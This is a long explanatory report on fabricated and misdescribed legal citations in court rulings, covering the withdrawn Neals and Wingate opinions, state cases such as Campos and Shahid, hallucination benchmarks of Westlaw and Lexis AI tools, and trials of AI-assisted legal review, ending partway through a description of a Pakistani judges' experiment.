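Several sentences in the two judges' letters are almost identical, including one saying that the draft should never have been docketed. The judges wrote to the same official a day apart and probably worked from a shared text. Their letters are still the best evidence of what happened, but their agreement is weaker corroboration than it would be if they had written independently.

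Wingate also defended the word "clerical", saying he meant that staff had failed to confirm certain information and that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. The second claim is hard to accept for every item on the list. Before pausing a law, a judge has to consider what harm it is likely to cause, so invented effects on universities are directly relevant.

A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft before it goes to Wingate. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

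### Grassley's inquiry and the missing originals

Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer, but not the other way around. She doubted that the cause of the Mississippi errors would ever become public unless an appeals court insisted.

Instead, it came out because Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 to ask. Grassley (2025) asked Wingate nine questions and compared Wingate's refusal to explain with another case assigned to him, in which a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Both judges replied in ordinary signed letters. Neither went through the errors one by one, although Grassley had asked them to.

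Grassley also wanted the original rulings back on the docket. Both judges said they had removed them from public view because people, particularly self-represented litigants, might cite them. The Outlook case shows that this risk was real. But the attorney general's office also made a good argument, that news reports had already quoted the flawed Mississippi order and readers could no longer compare the reports with the docket.

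A clear "withdrawn" label on the original would have largely addressed both concerns. Wingate wrote that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion, and he declined to re-docket the old one. The public can still find both originals only because the lawyers who complained attached copies to their filings. The clerks of court also keep copies under the courts' record-retention rules.

Readers can learn little from the replacements about what happened. Neals wrote in a footnote to his new opinion that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but the note leaves out the false quotations and ChatGPT. Grassley (2025) was wrong to tell Neals that the new opinion did not mention the old one. In Mississippi, the new order was stamped 20 July but signed 22 July. Wingate's account suggests that staff filed it under the old docket entry, which they updated to show the replacement.

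### State judges and the parties' fake cases

In many state courts, judges commonly ask a lawyer to draft the order, which the judge then signs, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. An invented case can therefore get into a ruling even if nobody in chambers uses AI.

That is probably what happened in a Georgia divorce. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before announcing the lawsuit by public notice. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both in an earlier filing and appeared to have prepared the order.

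The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch did not respond to that point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her appeal brief were also invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a three-judge panel threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. The panel suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

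The California case began with a dispute over a dog named Kyra. State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the appeals court's opinion, *In re the Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz*, often shortened to *Campos*. The fake case passed through several hands:

1. A blogger cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a landmark custody ruling, in a Reddit article about pets.
2. Leslie Munoz, who had the dog, received the article from a friend and cited *Twigg* in her declaration. Her cousin and lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter along with a second fake, *Marriage of Teegarden*.
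3. A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, rejected Joan Torres Campos's request for shared custody and told his lawyer to write the formal order.
4. Torres's lawyer put both cases into the order, although they supported the other side, and the commissioner signed it.
5. Bonar cited the cases on appeal. When challenged, she first insisted that they were real and supplied more false details about *Twigg*.

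Bonar later told the appeals court she had assumed that someone had already vetted citations in the trial court's official record. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* describes how each person accepted the case because the previous person had. Any of them who looked up the *Twigg* citation would have found an unrelated criminal case.

AI's role in this is less certain than the coverage suggests. Bonar conceded that she might have gotten false information from AI tools, but nobody established how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article.

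In March 2026, the appeals court held that judges who rely on fictional cases in any material way abuse their discretion, even if real law could have supported the same result. Such an abuse is normally a ground for overturning an order, but the court let this one stand because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and had not objected to the cases. The court also fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the state bar.

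A month earlier, in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026) had argued that California courts should always reverse a decision based on fabricated authority. Mixon, an attorney at the state's Court of Appeal, said appeals judges cannot review reasoning that rests on cases that do not exist. But under an automatic rule, a lawyer who spotted a fake case would have an incentive to stay quiet until the ruling, since the fake could then be used to undo a loss. The approach in *Campos* avoids that problem, but it left Torres to bear the consequences of his lawyer's failure to check.

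In the California Court of Appeal case *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's brief cited a nonexistent case and misstated the law. The mother's lawyer checked the brief and promptly told the court about both errors. In December 2024, Judge Irene Luna still ruled for the father and reproduced the part of his brief containing the errors almost word for word, including a missing space.

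The appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026, more than 17 months later, and assigned the case to a different judge. Its opinion does not mention AI, so AI may not have caused the error. The misstated law was arguably the more serious problem. Luna treated fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement for protection, but the statute lists it as one of four kinds of abuse. A search for invented citations would not have caught this mistake, because the statute is real.

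### What would have stopped each error

| Ruling | A check that would probably have worked | A check that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Neals | Comparing quotations and outcomes with the cited cases | Confirming that the cases exist |
| Wingate | Comparing names, declarations and quotations with the record and the law | Printing the cited cases |
| Georgia divorce | Looking up the two cases | A ban on AI in chambers |
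| *Campos* | Looking up the two cases | A ban on AI in chambers |
| *Contreras* | Following up the mother's warning | A ban on AI in chambers |

Neals's ban was in force when the intern broke it. Putting a ban in writing makes it clearer and makes it harder for staff to claim they didn't know about it, but someone still has to discover the violation. Review can catch AI errors whether or not staff admit to using AI.

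But both federal judges already had a review process, and the drafts bypassed it. A second reviewer doesn't help if a draft can still reach the docket unreviewed. A more direct safeguard would be to bar anyone from filing an opinion until the judge has approved that exact version. Neither judge described such a step in their letter.

One of Wingate's two new measures, printing the cases, might have exposed a problem with *Cousins*, but not the 11 wrong plaintiffs. The other, a second law clerk, could catch those by comparing the order with the complaint.

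Judges can require lawyers to certify the citations in proposed orders. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) introduced such a requirement in a Georgia trial court 11 days after the *Shahid* decision. Certification may make lawyers more careful, but the lawyer in *Campos* already had a duty to check citations and did not, so the judge's chambers should look up the cases too.

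California's standard on AI tells judges to verify AI material that they or their staff use. In a footnote added a week after the *Campos* decision, the appeals court said that the standard does not seem to cover proposed orders from lawyers, and that checking those is just as important.

Software can do part of this work, and both federal judges' chambers already use cite-checking tools that include AI. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that all five AI models it tested struggled with subtle errors. The misstated case outcomes in Neals's opinion are closer to such errors than an invented case is.

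### Why these cases give no error rate

The five rulings show that judges can miss false material, and the two federal ones show that staff use of AI can introduce it. The rulings don't show how often this happens.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, of which only 16 (1.2%) involved judges. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including some of judges' own orders. Of those matters, 1,264 were from 2026. The totals are growing quickly, but more people are also looking for such errors.

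The 1.2% does not mean that judges are more careful than lawyers, because lawyers and litigants file far more documents than judges issue, and judges have good reason to expose fake cases in briefs. The first tracker also counts only incidents that courts have identified, so it includes a judge's error only if that judge or another court acknowledges it.

To calculate an error rate, someone would have to know how many orders involved AI and what share of the errors came to light:

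error rate = errors found ÷ (AI-assisted orders × share of errors found)

The two federal orders alone are consistent with error rates that differ by a factor of 100. If federal judges issued 10,000 AI-assisted orders in 2025 and half of all serious errors came to light, the rate would be 2 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5), or 0.04%. If they issued 500 such orders and only a tenth of the errors came to light, it would be 2 ÷ (500 × 0.1), or 4%. These inputs are invented, but nobody has the figures to rule out either scenario.

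The share of errors found probably varies a lot with the litigants' legal resources. CorMedix was represented by a large law firm, and Mississippi by its attorney general. In a Senate speech, Grassley said he feared the truth might never have emerged if the errors had hurt a poor or self-represented litigant (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every ruling against them for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal. But people without a lawyer may not know how, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

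The winning side has little reason to check the order for errors. Some errors are also much easier to find than others. The state's lawyers could see that something was wrong just by reading the list of plaintiffs, but if an AI summary leaves out an important fact, the losing side has no fake quotation to point to.

Official statistics don't show how often court orders contain AI errors. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track, at the national level, what judges do about suspected AI use in court filings. That passage is about documents that parties file, though the Volokh Conspiracy took it to mean withdrawn opinions. A court could estimate its own error rate by recording which orders staff prepared with AI and having someone check a random sample of them against the record and the cited cases.

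## Tests of legal AI tools and the experts' objections

In coverage of the survey, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges decide matters that are very important to people, and that they "just can't gamble with a technology that is not fully understood" and "is known to hallucinate."

Daniel Linna, who co-led the survey, had sounded more hopeful a few days earlier, when The Law Reporters quoted him as saying that there are risks, "but there are benefits if we get this right." He and Posner could both be right, because Posner was describing the tools as they are, while Linna was describing what judges could gain by using them well. Which view should guide a judge depends on how often the tools are wrong and how many of the errors chambers would catch.

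Axios quoted one retired judge and several serving ones in an article that also cited the survey. Liam O'Grady, who retired from the federal bench in Virginia in 2023, recalled that his colleagues had "pretty grave doubts" about AI's reliability in the first months after ChatGPT came out. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, pointed out that courts kept holding video hearings after one lawyer appeared as a cat. But he thinks judges need to be more careful than lawyers, because if a signed order contains an error, "that's the law." Maritza Dominguez Braswell worries that so much attention to hallucinations could distract from bias and access to justice.

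### Stanford's 202 questions

In the best-known study, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only the company's own practice guides. They put the same questions to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Their peer-reviewed version, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* (2025), reported the same error range.

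Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the place or date, such as points on which appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should correct. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

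They graded the answers by hand in two steps. First they asked whether the answer was correct, and a single false statement was enough to fail it. Then they asked whether the sources supported the correct answers. Suppose the question is whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate.
- "No" is a hallucination.
- "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case on police warnings, is also a hallucination, because the source does not support the answer.
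- "Yes" without a source is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.

A fourth grader, who had not seen the original grades, marked 48 of the answers again and agreed with 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
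| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was false or cited the wrong source almost half the time.

Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk as in a Lexis+ AI answer, the extra length would raise the hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%. Length could explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools' rates, and misreading probably accounts for much of the rest. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often after the search had found useful documents. The most common problem for Lexis+ AI was a poor search, which contributed to 47%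 of its hallucinations.

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But it had no database or web search, and the researchers told it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably encouraged it to answer when it should have declined. A judge using a chatbot that searches the web is in a better position. Even with GPT-4's disadvantages, direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than its own.

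An earlier Stanford study found that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, according to the university's research summary, *AI on Trial* (Stanford HAI, 2024). The two studies used different questions, so the difference between that range and 17–33% doesn't measure how much a legal database helps.

Magesh and colleagues made their questions difficult on purpose and warn that their rates do not estimate how often the tools go wrong across all legal queries. A judge who asks easier questions should get fewer false answers. They also graded strictly, so a 350-word answer with one wrong sentence counted the same as an answer that was wrong throughout.

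### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching primary law. The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked for access to Westlaw's tool three times and the company had refused.

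LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported the results after Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford researchers access to the "right tool." Westlaw's AI hallucinated about twice as often as the tool they had tested first, but it also gave about twice as many accurate answers because it refused to answer far less often.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, which means about one answer in ten was inaccurate. The tests used hundreds of questions like those customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought Stanford had included types of questions that Westlaw rarely or never receives. He may well be right, but his post doesn't include the questions or grades, so outsiders can't check them.

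In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) later proposed replacing the term "hallucinations" with "errors", because people often take "hallucinations" to mean only fabrication. The change would also help judges, who might otherwise hear that a product no longer hallucinates and conclude that it no longer makes errors.

LexisNexis relies on the narrow meaning of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Artificial Lawyer that the company's data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis wrote that it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. One of the researchers' examples shows that an answer can meet that standard and still be wrong. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not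 exist, it attributed a real case, with a real citation, to him. A different judge had written the opinion, and hardly any court had ever cited it.

In April 2026, both companies told Wu that their tools had improved significantly since the study. They probably have, since Westlaw's 2024 tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, an article on the legal research site LLRX, notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel release of August 2025. But the companies' statements, as Wu reports them, include no new error rate.

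### Newer tests, without the market leaders

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, comes closer to everyday research. Several law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, and model answers to them. In July 2025, Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal research products called Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

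The AI products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of that score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78–81% and ChatGPT 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire press release about Alexi.

An accuracy score of 80% is an average of points, not the share of answers that were correct. Graders gave each answer between zero and three points, and a correct answer with minor errors or omissions got two. A tool would average 2.4 points, or 80%, if 80% of its answers were fully correct and 20% were worthless. A second tool would get the same score if 40% of its answers were fully correct and the other 60% reached the right conclusion with minor flaws. A judge could use the second tool much more safely than the first.

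The lawyers' lower score is misleading for a similar reason. They had fewer zeros than the AI products, and many of the points they lost were for omissions in short answers. On one question, about selling through an unlicensed broker in California, they understood that "broker" meant a securities dealer and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which answered as if the question were about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%. But the lawyers scored only 18% on a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over non-profits, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

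Judges in the Northwestern survey tended to trust legal-specific tools more than chatbots. The Vals results partly support that view. The legal products were no more accurate than ChatGPT, but they scored six points higher on sources, which matters to a judge who has to check the answer.

However, none of the three legal products was on Northwestern's list. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals lets vendors withdraw their products before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with bad results have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals also made the task easier by telling the products which jurisdiction to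 search. It has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

*Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, July 2026) reported that the company's new model, Thomson, was competitive with Claude Opus 4.8 and outperformed GPT-5.5 on a range of legal and general benchmarks. This suggests future Westlaw products will have a much stronger model than the 2024 tool. But a model's ranking against other models is weak evidence of how often a finished research product, with its own search and database, gives a judge a false answer.

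*Commit or Abstain?* cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models, which found that newer models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 has successors by now, so these results don't show that current models are unreliable, but they are a reason to test each new one.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and finds that studies appear slowly while the products change quickly. The studies also measure different things. In one, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's. This result is encouraging, but readers can prefer an answer with a mistake they haven't noticed.

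Current accuracy is therefore hard to express as a single number. By mid-2025, the best independently tested tools did at least as well as lawyers on typical research questions, though some of their answers were still badly wrong. There seems to be no comparable test of the current versions of Westlaw and Lexis, the research tools that federal judges are most likely to have. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still used Stanford's hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial tools. The true rates are probably lower now, especially on easier questions, but judges have only the vendors' claims about how much lower.

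### Four kinds of error and what a link reveals

An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because a link can't open a case that doesn't exist. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), in which two Tennessee lawyers filed more than 24 fake citations.

An invented quotation from a real case takes slightly more work to check, because the link opens a genuine decision and the reader has to search it for the quoted words. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel and generate first drafts of his appeal briefs. His main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented what courts had decided, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. Varona (2026) reports in *6th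 Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* that the court called his failures "inexcusable" and removed him from the case. CoCounsel is the third most used tool in the Northwestern survey, so this case is more relevant to judges than most stories about lawyers using ChatGPT.

To notice that a tool has misdescribed a real case, a reader has to understand the decision. The Westlaw tool that Stanford tested cited *Doo v. Packwood* as a case in which a court found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable. The trial court had said that, but the appeals court reversed it. A reader who skims the linked page could easily find the trial court's view and take it as confirmation. In another answer, the tool presented a company's statement about its own policy as the court's ruling.

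One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said that the AI tools on Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that don't support the legal principle they're cited for. The defender described asking about temporary insanity in Missouri and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case, but the case didn't support it.

A missed controlling authority is the hardest error to find, because the cited case can be real and support the answer. In a trial run before the main Stanford test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the old standard and that no court had overturned. Shepard's, the citator on Lexis, showed a positive symbol beside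 it. A reader who checked only the cited case would have approved the answer, and needed to know about *Dobbs* or search separately for later law to catch the error.

Omissions like this also affect questions about many states at once. Westlaw and Lexis both advertise AI surveys of all 50 states' laws, with Westlaw promising "current and thorough findings", according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). Vals asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The expected answer was three (Colorado, Maryland and New York), and none of the legal AI products found all three. A reader who followed a link to Maryland's law would not learn from it that New York's was missing. The products weren't using a special 50-state feature, which might have done better.

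Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases, which left the reader no link to check. They suspect that the product generated the answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the evidence that the statement was wrong. A judge should therefore be more suspicious of an unlinked sentence in an otherwise well-sourced answer than of the rest.

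### Why a guessing rate is not an error rate

Some tests of general-purpose models measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. They count how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so the share of all its responses that are false also depends on how many it answers correctly. Suppose that a model has a rate of 60% and answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It would guess wrongly on 18 of the other 30 and decline 12, so 18% of all its responses would be false, not 60%. If it answered only 40 correctly, 36% would be false.

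Neither figure can be applied to legal research with retrieval, because a test of factual knowledge doesn't measure failed searches or misread cases. A model that nearly always declines to answer when it lacks a fact could still report the opposite of what a court decided. Retrieving the answer first might also be enough for a model that often guesses to do well.

The tendency to guess matters most when the search finds nothing useful. On eight of the Vals questions, ChatGPT responded that it could not find the right documents. Vals notes that in such cases it would still answer from its training data, sometimes earning partial points. A judge would be better off if it said only that it could not find the documents.

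### Ten queries in one ruling

Even a modest error rate adds up when a ruling draws on several answers. Take Lexis+ AI's 17% from the Stanford test and a ruling that uses ten queries. Each answer has an 83% chance of containing no error, so the chance that all ten are clean is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 16%. The chance of at least one error is the rest:

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ = 0.84

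Now suppose that someone checks every answer and catches nine errors in ten. The chance of an error surviving in any one answer falls to 1.7%, and the chance of at least one in the ruling falls to 16%:

1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰ = 0.16

| Error rate per query | Source of the rate | At least one error, unchecked | At least one error, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Thomson Reuters' own tests | 65% | 10% |
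| 17% | Lexis+ AI, Stanford test | 84% | 16% |
| 33% | Westlaw, Stanford test | 98% | 29% |

These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. In practice, errors probably cluster. The tool may get most of ten queries wrong if they all concern the same obscure statute, and may get all ten right if they concern a familiar subject. Clustering lowers the chance that a given ruling contains any error but raises the number of errors in rulings that do. In the extreme case, where the ten answers are either all right or all wrong, the unchecked figure for Lexis+ AI would be 17% instead of 84%.

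The calculation also assumes that each bad answer contains one error and that every error the checker misses ends up in the ruling. Many would not, because judges don't use everything they read, and some would make no difference to the result.

The share of errors the checker catches matters more than any of this, and the figure of nine in ten is assumed, not measured in chambers. It seems realistic for invented cases and quotations. It may be too high for misdescribed cases and missed authorities, which are the errors that remain when a tool has a good database. If the checker caught only half of the errors, the chance of at least one remaining in the Lexis+ AI example would be 59%.

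Posner's objection therefore applies strongly to judges who use AI answers unchecked, and less to those who read the cited cases and search for what is missing. But careful checking reduces the benefit Linna hopes for. Stanford HAI reports that the law firm Paul, Weiss tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work that the firm found any efficiency gain hard to measure.

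## Experiments on AI-assisted legal work and AI-made rulings

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing US federal judges' work with and without AI. The closest evidence comes from law students and from trial judges in Pakistan. Eric Posner, the University of Chicago professor who objected to judges taking risks with AI, has also tested language models on cases that federal judges had decided in earlier experiments.

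In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the AI tool. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference in their work is probably due to the tool. A survey can't show whether AI caused a difference, because judges who choose to use it may already work faster than their colleagues.

### Law students with and without AI

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first such trial of legal analysis, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They let some students use GPT-4 and graded all the work without knowing who had used it. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval, which one judge in the Northwestern survey had used. Each student completed two tasks without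 AI and two with each tool, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit).

*Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, tested narrower kinds of help. Some students read complaints with AI summaries, and others read complaints in which AI had highlighted passages.

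| AI help | Students | Effect on quality | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59 | Slight, inconsistent gains | Large, consistent savings |
| o1-preview or Vincent AI | 127 | Better on four of six tasks | Savings on nearly all tasks |
| Highlighted complaints | 206, shared with the next row | No measured loss | 30% less |
| Summaries of complaints | | No gain | No saving |

The result for summaries is the least encouraging for judges, some of whom call AI summaries a huge time saver. Someone using a highlighted complaint is still reading the original text, while a careful reader of a summary may have to go back to the complaint anyway. But current models write better summaries than earlier ones, and a summary could save more time on a 5,000-page trial record than on a complaint.

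In the 2025 trial, students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, had about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. This is consistent with the usual argument that retrieval reduces hallucinations.

Law students are reasonable stand-ins for law clerks, but federal clerks tend to come from the top of their class, and AI may help them less. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz 2023), students at the bottom of the class did much better on law school exams when they used GPT-4, while those at the top did worse. Today's models might still help the strongest students.

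Another trial by Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, published in April 2026, bears on judges' fear that clerks will lose their skills. About 100 second- and third-year students synthesised legal materials, applied the rules and revised their analysis. Students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz attributes the improvement to a stronger understanding of the governing law and authorities. Law360 reports that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%.

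This is good evidence that using AI on a problem doesn't necessarily stop people from understanding it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of using AI during a year-long clerkship. The judges were worried about the skill of finding cases, which is different from understanding the law on one problem.

### How many wrong recommendations reviewers catch

A court's protection against AI errors depends largely on how many its staff catch. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this in a realistic court task.

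The researchers worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt collection cases. Only 6% of the people sued there respond. When someone doesn't, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. The court still has to check that the papers meet legal requirements, for example that the debt isn't too old, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused in 4% of them because of serious defects.

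The assistant, built on GPT-4.1, retrieves relevant pages from the case file, extracts quotations and tables, and discards any it can't find in the original. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, with links to the evidence. In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only half of the students saw the assistant's recommendations.

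The averages below are calculated from the published accuracy for each of seven requirements.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Students without the assistant | 88% |
| The assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

The assistant cut errors almost in half and reduced review time by 26%, or about 90 seconds per case. Students who used it spotted 17 of 18 cases in which the company's request didn't match its complaint, while the other students spotted 11.

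But human review added only about one percentage point to the assistant's own accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance, apparently because the students corrected many AI errors but introduced almost as many of their own. The figures cover 1,428 decisions, seven in each of 204 case reviews. The assistant was wrong on about 104 of them. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these errors, which would leave fewer than about 52 uncorrected. The students still made about 90 wrong decisions, so roughly 40 or more came from rejecting a correct recommendation or running out of time.

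For each requirement, students using the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases where students without it got the point right. These losses were much smaller than the gains from following correct advice.

"Most" is well short of nine errors in ten, and these errors were relatively easy to catch. A reviewer can check whether a complaint states the date of the last payment by reading one quotation, but no single quotation can show a clerk whether AI has found every discriminatory remark in a set of depositions. On the other hand, a clerk has more than ten minutes and usually has briefs from both sides, each pointing out what the other left out. In the Los Angeles cases, the assistant partly substituted for the missing opponent.

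The accuracy figures also depend on an answer key written by law student research assistants. Three reviewed each case, and the majority's answer was used. Two reviewers agreed 92% of the time on whether the papers proved the balance owed, but nearly all cases met that requirement, so they would often have agreed by chance. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disputable.

### Why people follow a recommendation

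Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

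Both findings matter for chambers because correcting a misdescribed case takes more effort than accepting it, and judges who like AI are the most likely to use it. But labelling data is different from legal work, and according to the report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Federal judges sign their orders and may have to explain them to an appeals court, which should encourage more care.

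In a study of 167 federal magistrate judges, which did not involve AI, researchers found that framing and anchoring (sticking too closely to a first figure or answer) affected the judges' decisions. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible Judgments* cites the study in arguing that a badly designed AI tool could make a judge's assumptions even harder to see. An AI memo that opens with a recommended outcome could plausibly act as an anchor, though so could a clerk's memo.

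Judge Rodriguez has AI draft a ruling only "after deciding on his judgment". The Los Angeles trial doesn't test this safeguard, because the students saw the AI's recommendation before they decided. A useful trial would give two groups of clerks the same motion and have only one group write down a tentative answer before seeing the AI's answer.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This is a poor measure of over-reliance because it also counts people who agreed with a correct recommendation for good reasons. The comparison in the Los Angeles trial is better because it isolates wrong recommendations that people would probably have avoided on their own.

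The way a tool displays its answers may also affect how judges can and will use them, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. Their main examples are two opinions in which federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom wrote about consulting chatbots on the meaning of words. In one, he had asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The essay does not test its claim, but the Los Angeles assistant's verified quotations are an example of the kind of design they have in mind.

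### An experiment with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report the only large trial with sitting judges. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and retrieves passages from about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. About half of the country's trial judges volunteered, and the researchers assigned them at random:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six 90-minute sessions on using it.
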